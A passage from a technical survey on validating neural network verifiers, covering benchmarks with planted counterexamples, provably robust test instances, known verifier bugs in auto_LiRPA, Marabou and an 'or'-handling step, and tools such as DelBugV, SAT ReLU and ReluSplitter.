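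The planted answers also revealed errors that comparing verifiers' verdicts would have missed. On 39 instances, at least one verifier returned a false UNSAT, and on 38 of these no other verifier found a counterexample. The exception is the single instance behind the "100%", where both versions of Marabou returned SAT.

Marabou 2023 also returned UNSAT on all 30 regular instances of the three networks where it failed. No other verifier proved any of them. Without the planted instances, Marabou would have appeared to outperform the other verifiers on these networks.

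The paper's appendix on whether α,β-CROWN's verdicts depend on its random seed conflicts with the main results. The appendix names two average-pooling networks with ε = 0.2, which have zero and one hidden counterexamples according to the main results. For the first, it reports that input splitting returned UNSAT on 75% of the planted instances and timed out on 25%, which is impossible if there are none. For the second, it reports that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 55.6% to 66.7% of the planted instances, depending on the seed, and timed out on every regular one.

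These figures resemble the main results for the two average-pooling networks with ε = 0.5. The appendix probably gives the wrong radius, but that doesn't fully explain the figures, because those networks have nine and ten hidden counterexamples, and neither 75% of nine nor 55.6% of ten is a whole number. The appendix figures may come from other trained copies of the networks. The main finding in the appendix, that the false UNSAT verdicts recur with every seed, is plausible, but the main results or a rerun of the public instances would be a better source for exact counts.

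### The average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA

All the false UNSAT verdicts from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from networks with average pooling. The first version of the paper suggested a fault in how the verifiers handled that layer, and the final version traces the fault to auto_LiRPA, the library both verifiers use to compute bounds.

A pooling layer has a kernel size, which is the width of the window it averages, and a stride, which is how far the window moves each time. auto_LiRPA treated the two as equal, which would mean that windows never overlap. They are equal in many networks because PyTorch uses the kernel size as the stride by default. When they differed, the library returned wrong bounds without an error.

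A row of three pixels a, b and c, each between 0 and 0.5, shows how this can lead to a false UNSAT. The window covers two pixels and moves one at a time, and the margin is 0.9 minus the sum of the pooled values:

- **Correct stride of 1:** the pooled values are (a + b)/2 and (b + c)/2. Their sum can reach 1.0, so the margin can fall to −0.1 and the property is violated.
- **Assumed stride of 2:** the second window starts at c and extends past the end of the row. If the code ignores the missing pixel, the pooled values are (a + b)/2 and c/2. Their sum can reach only 0.75, so the computed margin never falls below 0.15 and the verifier returns UNSAT.

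The middle pixel belongs to both windows, but the faulty calculation counts it once.

NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN search for proofs in different ways. NeuralSAT, for example, adapts an algorithm from logic solvers. But a search is no more reliable than the bounds it receives. For the average-pooling network with ε = 0.5 and 25 inputs, both verifiers wrongly returned UNSAT on all nine planted instances when they used activation splitting, and no other verifier reached a verdict. A project that used the two to check each other would have found them in agreement on all nine instances and missed the errors. A project should list the libraries that two verifiers share before treating them as independent.

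The bug did not appear on the average-pooling network with ε = 0.5 and 75 inputs, where no verifier returned UNSAT on any of the ten hidden counterexamples. Neither α,β-CROWN nor NeuralSAT proved any of the network's regular instances. The bounds on this network were probably so loose that even the error could not lift them above zero. A planted instance exposes a fault only if the faulty verifier comes close enough to a proof, so a suite needs several networks of varying difficulty for each operator. The verifier's settings also matter. On the nine instances where activation splitting always failed, α,β-CROWN returned UNSAT on six with input splitting, and NeuralSAT on three.

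Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Ladner and colleagues list Huan Zhang, a co-author of the benchmark, as the faculty advisor of the α,β-CROWN team. The benchmark still exposed a fault in that team's verifier, but anyone who wants an independent suite should know about this connection.

This bug would have been harmless for the camera classifier described earlier, because the declared range allows only 2 × 2 windows with stride 2. A new version of the classifier with stride 1 would have triggered it.

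### The unexplained errors in Marabou

Marabou 2023 wrongly returned UNSAT on all ten planted instances of a tanh network with 75 inputs and on 19 of the 20 planted vision transformer instances. It did not return UNSAT on any of the eight instances of a smaller tanh network. Marabou's developers suspect the errors come from how it works with the quadratic programming engine in Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver, but nobody has established the cause.

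The 2024 version made no such errors, but this doesn't show that the fault is gone, because that version does not accept the vision transformers and left every planted tanh instance undecided. A project could exclude tanh and transformers from its declared range, as it could exclude padded pooling, but with pooling it would know which code was wrong. If Marabou's fault lies in its use of Gurobi, any other network that runs the same code could trigger it.

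### Shrinking a failing network to find the fault

A false UNSAT on a network with thousands of neurons gives a developer little idea of where to look for the bug. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) adapts delta debugging to this problem. The technique repeatedly simplifies an input that triggers a bug, as long as the bug still appears.

The tool DelBugV starts with a failing instance, the faulty verifier and a second verifier, the oracle, whose verdict it treats as correct. It makes one simplification to the network and runs both verifiers again. If they still reach opposite verdicts, or if the faulty one returns an invalid counterexample, DelBugV keeps the smaller network and continues from there. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another. It stops when no simplification preserves the failure or time runs out.

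DelBugV has three ways to simplify a network, and each relies on a counterexample that one of the verifiers has supplied:

- **Removing a ReLU layer:** DelBugV runs the network on the counterexample. It replaces each ReLU whose input is positive there with a plain copy of the input, and every other ReLU with zero. The layer is then linear, so DelBugV can merge it with the next one.
- **Removing a convolution:** DelBugV rewrites the convolutional layer as a fully connected one, then removes its ReLUs and merges it in the same way.
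- **Merging two neurons:** If both are active on the counterexample, DelBugV averages their incoming weights and adjusts the outgoing one. Suppose that the neurons have values 2 and 4 and outgoing weights 3 and 1. Together they contribute 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10 to a neuron in the next layer. The merged neuron has value 3, so its outgoing weight must be 10/3. If only one of the two is active, DelBugV deletes the other.

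All three leave the network's output on that counterexample unchanged, apart from rounding, while the output elsewhere may change a great deal.

Elsaleh and Katz tested the tool on 13 disagreements from VNN-COMP 2021 involving Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl. It removed between 95% and 99% of the neurons, with a reported average of 96.8%. Eleven of the networks came from the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, and each shrank from 310 neurons to between 6 and 13. The largest network shrank from 9,326 neurons to 12. Removing ReLU layers accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction.

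In six cases, simplification left only an input and an output layer, with no activation function between them. If a verifier still gets such a network wrong, the remaining fault cannot lie in its treatment of ReLUs, so the developer can check how it reads the file or the property, or its linear arithmetic. But the small network may trigger a different bug from the original one, so after a repair the developer should rerun the original instance as well as the small one. Simplification could also reverse the roles, making the faulty verifier right and the oracle wrong. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely and suggest using several oracles that must agree.

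DelBugV starts from a verifier failure, which SoundnessBench can supply. To shrink a false UNSAT, DelBugV normally needs an oracle, which may time out or have the same bug as the verifier. With a SoundnessBench instance, a tester could use the planted counterexample x_c instead. After each simplification, the tester would evaluate the network once at x_c. If x_c still violated the property, any UNSAT would be false. DelBugV's published methods cover fully connected and convolutional layers, so a tester would have to add a rule for average pooling.

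### Small networks, narrow margins and stronger attacks

The networks in SoundnessBench are small, with at most 75 inputs, whereas the camera classifier has 1,024. Zhou and colleagues kept to this scale because these networks were already difficult for verifiers, as the undecided instances show. The benchmark could therefore miss a fault that appears only in large networks, such as an error in how a verifier divides work that exceeds its memory. A project can train its own networks with its own operators, but nobody has shown that the method can hide counterexamples in a realistic image classifier with an ε as small as 2/255.

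At the planted points, the wrong class probably leads by very little, because training stops increasing its lead once it reaches 0.01. This narrow lead makes the instances sensitive, since a bound that is slightly too high can produce a false UNSAT. It also means small differences in arithmetic could change the label at x_c, so the tester should replay every planted point with the software and precision that the project will use.

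The planted counterexamples are also all near corners of the box, so a verifier that wrongly skips part of the interior could pass. Zhou and colleagues deliberately put faults into two verifiers, and the benchmark detected the faults only when they were fairly large. A project that builds its own suite could place some counterexamples in the interior, but it would have to check that training still hides them.

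The construction method and the 466 instances are public, so a developer can learn that the counterexamples lie near corners of the input box and aim an attack there. A box with 10 inputs has only 1,024 corners, so a program could quickly try them all. VNN-COMP included the benchmark in 2025, and the α,β-CROWN team supplied new networks for 2026, including a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. For a validation suite, the tester should train new networks and keep the planted points secret from the verifier's developers.

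Even a secret counterexample is hidden only from the attacks the tester has tried. The filter used up to five million steps per instance, yet the verifiers found some of the remaining counterexamples, including seven of the ten in one average-pooling network. As attacks improve, more planted instances will end in a quick SAT before the proof code runs, so the tester should repeat the filtering with the strongest current attacks before each validation. An instance that fails the filter still has a known answer and can test the proof code when the attack is turned off.

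## Building test cases whose property is proved to hold

Instances with planted counterexamples cannot test whether a verifier can prove a property, so a validation suite also needs instances whose property is known to hold. The correct answer on these is UNSAT, so the tester can count how many the verifier proves and treat any SAT answer as an error.

Reliable labels of this kind are scarce, and many benchmarks take their labels from verifiers. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), for example, lists 713 instances, of which 444 are known to be UNSAT, 136 are known to be SAT, and 133 have no label because no existing verifier could solve them. If a verifier had wrongly returned UNSAT and no other tool had contradicted it, the error would have become part of the ground truth.

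Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build networks for which a short mathematical argument or, in some cases, a separate computation establishes robustness before any verifier runs. Their generator, VeriStress-GT, uses nine constructions, and they tested five verifiers on 225 of its instances. The property holds in all 225, so a program that always answered UNSAT would get a perfect score. A tester has to mix such instances with ones that violate the property and make sure that file names and order don't reveal the answers.

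### Two ReLUs that share an input

The toy network used earlier, y = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) + 0.1, is a small case of the paired-bias construction. In the full version, s is the output of a convolution filter at one position in the image. Two neurons receive the same s but add different biases, b and c, with b > c. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, and s + b is larger than s + c, so

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) ≥ 0 for every s.

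The correct class scores Γ plus the average of these differences over all pairs and positions, and every other class scores zero. The margin is therefore at least Γ. If Γ is positive, the network is robust for every possible input, inside or outside the box.

A verifier finds this hard to prove if it bounds the two neurons separately, and the generator makes it harder by choosing biases that leave both neurons unstable. Let s lie in [−1, 1], with b = 0.1, c = −0.1 and Γ = 0.05:

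| Range of s | ReLU(s + 0.1) | ReLU(s − 0.1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | s + 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.1 to 1 | s + 0.1 | s − 0.1 | 0.2 |

The true margin lies between 0.05 and 0.25. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1.1] for the first ReLU and [0, 0.9] for the second, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.05 − 0.9 = −0.85. Bounding the ReLUs with straight lines raises this to −0.355, because the best lower line for the first, 0.45(s + 0.1), is 0.405 below the upper line for the second, 0.45(s + 1), everywhere. The bound is still negative, so it doesn't prove the property. The verifier has to split at s = 0.1. Below that point the second ReLU is zero, so the first minus the second cannot be negative. Above it both ReLUs are linear and the difference is exactly 0.2.

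One pair needs one split, but a convolutional layer can contain thousands of pairs. Suppose a hundred such pairs respond to different parts of the image. Settling one raises the average by about 0.004. In the branch where every settled pair contributes zero, the verifier has to settle 88 pairs before its bound rises above zero.

The argument holds whatever layers come before the pairs, so a tester can put any declared operator there, such as padded average pooling, and keep the label. However, the instance cannot reveal a fault in how a verifier computes that operator, because the property also holds for the wrong values of s that the fault would produce. The instance shows only that the verifier accepts the operator and can finish a proof with it.

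### A margin that is smallest at a corner

The input-corner construction uses a function whose largest value over a box is easy to find. Take two inputs, u and v, each in [−1, 1], and let

h = ReLU(u + v) + 2 ReLU(u − v).

This function is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The ReLU of a linear expression is convex, and so is any sum of such terms with positive weights. Every point x in the box is also a weighted average of the corners, x = Σ λᵢvᵢ, where the weights λᵢ are at least zero and add up to 1. Convexity then gives

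h(x) ≤ Σ λᵢ h(vᵢ) ≤ the largest value of h at any corner.

Four evaluations therefore determine the maximum of h over the whole box. At (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) h is 0, at (1, 1) it is 2, and at (1, −1) it is 4. If the correct class always scores 0 and its rival scores h − 4.1, the margin is 4.1 − h, which is concave and has its smallest value, 0.1, at the corner (1, −1). In general, the generator adds a chosen buffer γ to the largest corner value, and γ becomes the guaranteed margin.

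Interval arithmetic bounds the two ReLUs as if both could reach their maximum at the same input, although the first does so at (1, 1) and the second at (1, −1). This gives an upper bound of 6 on h and a lower bound of −1.9 on the margin. Bounding the ReLUs with straight lines improves these to 5 and −0.9. If the verifier then splits on the sign of u + v and uses straight lines again, the lower bound on the margin is 0.1 in both halves, which completes the proof because the margin is always positive.

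An instance like this can also expose a verifier that searches too large a region. If it searched [−1.1, 1.1], it would find h = 4.4 at (1.1, −1.1) and could report a counterexample outside the permitted box. On a violated instance, the same verifier might return a valid counterexample, which would hide the fault.

A box with twenty inputs already has about a million corners, so Troxell and colleagues let the scores depend on only some of the network's 100 inputs. They used between 16 and 4,096 ReLUs, with slopes on a scale of up to a million. With slopes that steep, a tester should check that rounding error in the network cannot reach γ.

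### The other constructions

Five more constructions come with a written proof:

- **Mutually exclusive activation patterns (MEAP):** two neurons receive γ + s and γ − s. These add up to 2γ, so at least one of them is always γ or more, and the larger ReLU output never falls below γ. A verifier that treats the neurons separately has to allow for both being zero.
- **Constant on the box:** the first part of the network gives the same output for every input in the box. One evaluation then settles the label, however deep the rest of the network is.
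- **Contractive convolutions:** each block shrinks differences between inputs by at least a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.8, ten blocks reduce a change of 0.02 to about 0.002. If the final weights add up to 4 in absolute value, the score moves by less than 0.009, so an initial margin of 0.01 is enough.
- **Fixed-ordering attention:** attention layers, the main component of transformers, combine information from different parts of the input according to computed weights. Here the proof shows that no permitted change alters which part gets the highest weight, and then limits how far the layer's output can move.
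- **Dominant-key attention:** one part of the input always receives at least ρ times the combined weight of the others. With ρ = 9, that is at least 90% of the total, so the output stays close to that part's value.

The polynomial construction gives weaker evidence that the property holds, because it relies on a numerical search. Its networks raise each hidden neuron's input to a power, which makes the margin a polynomial. The generator finds a point where the margin is exactly zero and places the box a small distance δ away from it. Another part of the decision boundary could still pass through the box, so Troxell and colleagues check by minimizing the squared margin from 50 random starting points. They discard the instance if the search finds a value below 10⁻⁶.

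A global proof that the boundary stays outside would establish the label, but this search can miss a crossing, just as an attack can miss a counterexample. By this count, 172 of the 225 labels are based on a written argument, 31 on an optimization solver and 22 on an unsuccessful search. A tester should leave those 22 out of the ground truth or establish their labels another way.

Where it is feasible, testing every possible input can prove that a property holds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) lists exhaustive testing among the sources of its verdicts for NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 pieces of neural network code. A computer can test all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs to a function of one 32-bit number, but a function of two such numbers has too many to test.

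### Computing the exact radius

The exact robustness radius r* is the size of the smallest input change that makes another class score as high as the correct one. For the toy network with the constant −0.05, starting from s = 0, the margin reaches zero at s = −0.95, so r* = 0.95. The property holds for any ε below r* and is violated for any ε above it. These instances resemble real networks more than the ones above do, because the weights need no special pattern and every layer can affect the answer.

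On larger networks, a solver has to find r*. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) showed how to state the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input s between l and u and output z, the program adds a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

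z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ s − l(1 − a).

The first and third constraints force z to be zero if a = 0, and the second and fourth force z to equal s if a = 1, so together they describe the ReLU exactly. For each rival class, the solver finds the smallest input change that makes its score equal the predicted class's score, and the smallest of these changes is r*. The 31 instances of this type have 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons, and ε ranges from 0.5r* to 0.9999r*.

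The solver usually enforces these exact constraints with inexact arithmetic. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) states that virtually all such solvers work with rounded numbers and accept small violations of the constraints. If a solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, a neuron with u = 100 can output 0.001 instead of 0. That error is larger than the whole remaining margin in the toy network with ε at 0.999 times r*, which is 0.00095.

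*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) checked the decisions of the open-source solver SCIP in exact arithmetic. The vast majority were correct, but SCIP sometimes wrongly discarded part of the search, and stricter tolerances only partly solved this.

### Whether a solver's label is independent

Some verifiers use solvers of the same kind. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks and needs a license for the commercial solver Gurobi on some benchmarks. NeuralSAT also uses Gurobi, and according to its project page, one step solves a mixed-integer program to find which neurons are stable. nnenum uses the open-source solver GLPK, with Gurobi as an option. PyRAT's published description mentions no such solver. If Gurobi produced the labels, they would be more independent of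 PyRAT than of NeuralSAT.

A fault shared by the solver and the verifier does harm only when it makes the solver overestimate the radius. Suppose the solver overestimates the toy radius as 0.96. The tester sets ε to 0.999 times that, about 0.959, and labels the instance as holding, although every s from −0.959 to −0.95 is a counterexample. A verifier with the same fault returns UNSAT and passes, while a correct verifier returns SAT and is marked wrong. If the solver had underestimated the radius as 0.94, the property would still hold and the label would be right.

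When a verifier returns SAT on an exact-radius instance, the tester should check the counterexample on the network before marking the result as false, because a valid counterexample proves the label wrong. This check cannot catch a wrong label if all verifiers share the error and return UNSAT. The suite should therefore also include some instances at half the radius, where the label is wrong only if the radius was overstated by at least a factor of two.

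Checking results with a second solver is another safeguard. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* compared Gurobi with the open-source solver Cbc on a network that reads handwritten digits. With Gurobi, the verifier found that 4.38% of the images were open to attack. With Cbc, it narrowed the figure only to between 4.30% and 4.82%, which is consistent with the Gurobi result. Verification took about 19 seconds per image with Cbc and 3.5 with Gurobi.

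An exact solver could remove most of the dependence. SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, can solve mixed-integer linear programs without rounding and write a certificate of its reasoning. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) explains that a simple program can check such a certificate without the solver. Network weights suit this method because every floating-point number is exactly a fraction. The tester would fix ε, use SCIP to prove that no rival class can match the correct class's score inside the box, and check the proof with the separate program.

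The certificate would not cover the translation from network to constraints. If the translating code sets l to −0.5 for a neuron whose input can reach −1, the constraints exclude every input that takes the neuron below −0.5. The checked proof would then apply to a smaller region than the tester intended. This is the same fault as the toy verifier's, but in the translation step. Speed may also be a problem. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reviewed earlier exact and conservative solvers and found that their performance was limited and found no use of them in neural network verification. The small networks used here would be a reasonable place to try the new mode.

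### What the five verifiers answered

Troxell and colleagues ran the verifiers on a server with 32 processor cores and a stated limit of 600 seconds per instance. The detailed results for the polynomial networks give a limit of 360 seconds instead. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT ran on machines with graphics processors in VNN-COMP 2025, so their times here may not be their best. The table shows how many instances each verifier proved:

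| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive convolutions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Input corner | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dominant-key attention | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
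| Fixed-ordering attention | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Constant on the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **225** | **193** | **188** | **160** | **122** | **105** |

The paper's totals match these sums except for nnenum, for which it reports 102 proofs. Many of the zeros occur because the verifier does not support the network, so they are not evidence about its proof methods.

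The contractive networks are a useful first check that a verifier works at all, but they do not distinguish between the five verifiers. The MEAP networks do, since PyRAT proved all 14 and Marabou only two. On the exact-radius instances, NeuralSAT did best, but α,β-CROWN, which also uses mixed-integer programming, proved no more than PyRAT, so the choice of solver alone does not explain the results.

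PyRAT left every planted instance undecided, but its 160 proofs here show that its proof code can return UNSAT on a wide range of networks. These proofs don't show that PyRAT is sound, because a verifier that examined too small a region would prove these instances even more easily.

Marabou returned SAT on five instances labelled as holding, NeuralSAT on two and nnenum on one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances and give the instances at 0.999 times the exact radius as an example. Rounding or a small tolerance can cause the same error in the toy network, where ε is 0.94905. If a verifier rounds ε to 0.95, its region includes s = −0.95, where the margin is zero. If it uses the exact ε but treats any margin below 0.001 as a violation, it accepts s = −0.94905 as a counterexample, although the margin there is 0.00095. A strict replay rejects both inputs,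 the first because it lies outside the region and the second because the correct class still scores highest.

### The bug in handling "or"

A tester can also create violated instances by setting ε slightly above the exact radius. Troxell and colleagues used such instances to find a false UNSAT in a widely used open-source verifier. They removed the verifier's name from their description of the bug to keep the paper anonymous during peer review.

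A robustness property with five classes has four possible violations, one for each rival that could overtake the correct class. The specification joins them with "or", so a single feasible alternative makes the answer SAT. The verifier had an optional early step that checked the alternatives one after another with a mixed-integer solver. It appeared to return only the result of the last check. Suppose that the second rival can win and the others cannot:

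| Rival checked | Can it win? | Status in the faulty code | Correct status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | UNSAT | Still open |
| Second | Yes | SAT | SAT, stop here |
| Third | No | UNSAT | – |
| Fourth | No | UNSAT | – |

The faulty code finds the violation and then overwrites it. Troxell and colleagues proposed a fix, which the developers approved. The step now returns SAT as soon as it finds a feasible alternative, and UNSAT only after it has ruled out all of them. If it finds no feasible alternative but cannot rule them all out, it returns "unknown".

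Instances just beyond the exact radius are good for exposing this bug because usually only the nearest rival can win there. With a much larger ε, all four rivals might be able to win, including the last one checked, and the faulty code would correctly return SAT. The bug also goes undetected if the nearest rival is checked last, so a suite for the five-class camera classifier should contain at least one violated instance for each of the four rivals.

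Instances that hold could never have exposed this bug and could even have made the verifier look better. If the solver failed to settle the first three alternatives but ruled out the fourth, the faulty code would return UNSAT. That verdict is correct on an instance that holds, so the suite would count it as a proof even though the verifier had not completed one.

### Choosing instances that the verifier can finish

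A suite that produces mostly timeouts tells the tester little, and one that the verifier solves instantly may never reach its splitting code. Troxell and colleagues describe the difficulty of an instance with five numbers, which a tester can estimate without running a complete verifier:

- the smallest margin found by sampling the box
- the gap between that margin and the lower bound from interval arithmetic, divided by the margin
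- the share of neurons that are unstable
- how many different local slopes the margin has within the box, on a logarithmic scale
- how many inputs the margin effectively depends on

The relative gap is the easiest measure to use. If it is below 1, interval arithmetic alone proves the property. In the paired-bias example, the sampled margin is about 0.05 and the interval bound is −0.85, so the relative gap is 0.9/0.05 = 18. The tester can change the gap by changing only Γ, so three versions of the same network can test three parts of the proof code. With Γ = 1, the gap is 0.9 and intervals are enough. With Γ = 0.5, the gap is 1.8 and the verifier needs linear bounds but no splitting. With Γ = 0.05, the verifier has to split.

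No single number predicts a timeout. In an older benchmark of digit classifiers, the last 16 instances had relative gaps above 200,000, far larger than the rest, and Troxell and colleagues consider these gaps the main obstacle there. In another benchmark, at most two of the five verifiers could prove the instances that depended on more than 1,000 inputs. The share of unstable neurons made little difference to timeouts when the margin depended on few inputs. The camera classifier has 1,024 inputs, so tests on small networks could overstate how often the verifier will finish on it.

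The tester can start with a few instances of each construction, note the difficulty at which the verifier begins to time out, and generate the rest on both sides of that point. For polynomial networks, changing the degree is one way to adjust the difficulty. With a 300-second limit, α,β-CROWN proved all five instances of degree 16 but two of the five of degree 22. ReluSplitter, the tool from *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, can also make an existing instance harder without changing its answer.

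The tester should finalize the set of instances before the validation run and keep the results of the trial runs. A timeout in a trial is a good reason to replace an instance with an easier one, but an instance that produced a wrong verdict has to stay in the suite because the wrong verdict is a finding.

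## Deriving known answers from logic formulas and transformed networks

Hiding a counterexample takes a training run for each network, and a provably robust network needs a mathematical argument. A tester who wants hundreds of instances can get them with less work by translating logic problems with known answers into networks, or by rewriting labelled instances in ways that cannot change the verdict.

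### Turning a logic formula into a network

The SAT ReLU benchmark translates logic formulas. Ladner and colleagues describe it as 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, each turned into a network with one hidden layer. Edoardo Manino and colleagues explain the encoding in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They adapted it from a proof that verifying a ReLU network is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula whose clauses have three terms each can be true. The encoding works for clauses of any length, so two variables are enough to show it:

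(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

Each clause rules out one of the four combinations of true and false, so nothing satisfies all four. The network takes a and b as inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "a or b" this is ReLU(1 − a − b). A negated variable counts as 1 minus the variable, so "a or not b" becomes ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b)), which is ReLU(b − a). The first output subtracts all the clause neurons from 1:

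y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

y₁ never exceeds 1, and it reaches 1 only when every clause neuron outputs zero. But the inputs can also be fractions. At a = b = 0.5 all four neurons output zero, so y₁ = 1 even though the formula is unsatisfiable. A second output, with two neurons per variable, excludes such points:

y₂ = ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(2b − 1)

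The part that depends on a equals a up to 0.5 and 1 − a from there on. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. The same is true for b. A counterexample has to meet both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which happens only where the inputs satisfy the formula:

| a, b | y₂ | y₁ with all four clauses | y₁ without the last clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
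| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With all four clauses, no input meets both conditions, so the correct verdict is UNSAT. If the last clause is removed, a = b = 1 is a counterexample.

The published code matches this derivation. One file, for a formula with 21 variables and 126 clauses, has a hidden layer of 126 + 2 × 21 = 168 neurons. It restricts the inputs to between 0 and 1 and asserts that y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 never occur together.

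An error in such an encoding would produce wrong labels. The earlier complexity proof used a different condition, ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) ≤ δ for a small δ, which was meant to force x close to 0 or 1. Manino and colleagues point out that every x between 0 and 1 meets it. With δ = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for instance, both terms are zero. A benchmark built on that condition would label the four-clause network UNSAT, although a = b = 0.5 would be a valid counterexample.

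### Generating formulas with a known status

To make a satisfiable formula, the generator first assigns true or false to each variable and then draws random clauses that this assignment satisfies. The assignment is a planted counterexample, so the answer is known without running a solver.

To make an unsatisfiable formula, the generator starts from the contradiction "a and not a". It then repeatedly picks a clause C and a variable v that C does not contain, and replaces C with "C or v" and "C or not v". Whichever value v takes, one of the new clauses reduces to C, so the formula stays unsatisfiable. Splitting both original clauses on b gives the four-clause example above.

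A tester can independently check the labels of small instances by trying every assignment (about 2.1 million for 21 variables). The public generator, in emanino's *NeuroCodeBench* repository, accepts a random seed, so a tester can also create instances that the verifier's developers have never seen.

### What these networks can expose

The constraint y₂ ≤ 0 holds only when every input is exactly 0 or 1, so all counterexamples lie at corners of the box. A verifier that examined only [0.001, 0.999] would miss them all, whereas a region up to 2% too small can still contain the planted points in SoundnessBench. The weights and biases are small whole numbers, so evaluating the network at a corner involves no rounding.

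The unsatisfiable instances leave much more room for numerical error. If y₂ is at most 0.01, the inputs are so close to a corner that at least one clause neuron outputs 0.99 or more, and y₁ is at most 0.01. A small tolerance therefore cannot explain a SAT verdict on these instances.

Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on their NeuroCodeBench 2.0 collection, which includes 96 SAT ReLU instances. Only PeSCo declared unsafe code safe, the equivalent of a false UNSAT, and it did so ten times, always on SAT ReLU networks. CBMC returned 41 correct verdicts on these networks and 24 wrong ones, all false alarms. These verifiers were not designed for neural networks, but the results show that the encoding can catch unsound reasoning.

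An earlier version of the code collection, from before SAT ReLU was added, exposed a fault in ESBMC, a verifier that Manino's team helps develop. One proof technique had been implemented incorrectly, and this had gone unnoticed. The team ran old and new versions of ESBMC on the current 912 instances and found that the number of wrong verdicts fell from 295 to zero after the earlier collection's release.

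SAT ReLU is less useful for measuring how much a verifier can prove. In preliminary tests that emanino reports, Marabou solved every satisfiable instance instantly but began to time out on unsatisfiable ones with more than two variables. One likely reason is that y₁ equals 1 at the centre of the box whenever each clause has at least two terms, so the verifier cannot complete the proof by bounding y₁ alone and has to combine both outputs. A tester should therefore include very small unsatisfiable formulas.

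The networks also contain only fully connected layers and ReLUs. For the camera classifier, they would test the splitting code and the handling of the region, but not convolution or pooling.

### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

ReluSplitter, which makes existing instances harder, is the work of Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen. In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, they use the fact that any number is its positive part minus its negative part. If z is the input to a ReLU and τ is any constant, then z − τ = ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z), and so

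ReLU(z) = ReLU(ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) + τ).

In their example, z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. That puts z between 3 and 7, so the original neuron is always active and a verifier can treat it as linear. With τ = 4.5, two new neurons replace it:

| x₁, x₂ | z | ReLU(z − 4.5) | ReLU(4.5 − z) | First minus second, plus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
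| 2, 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 4, 2 | 7 | 2.5 | 0 | 7 |

The output is the same, but both new neurons are unstable. Before the split, a verifier using linear bounds computed the output as exactly z. Now the lines parallel to z place the output only between about z − 0.94 and z + 0.94. If the proof depends on this neuron closely cancelling another, the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

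ReluSplitter can also scale the two neurons by different factors and undo the scaling in the next layer. Neurons that it does not split pass through the extra layer unchanged. In a convolutional layer, it must replace a whole filter because all positions share the same weights. It then searches for the τ that makes the most positions unstable.

The tool uses auto_LiRPA to choose τ. The identity is true for every τ, so a wrong bound, such as one caused by that library's pooling bug, could not make the new instance's label wrong, though it could make the instance easier than intended.

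### How much slower the verifiers became

Li and Nguyen selected instances that the verifiers could solve quickly, split neurons in the first ReLU layer, and allowed three times the original time limit. They report the extra time as a multiple of the original time, so 1.0 means that verification took twice as long. The averages were:

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | nnenum | Marabou |
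|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 156 | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 1.84 |
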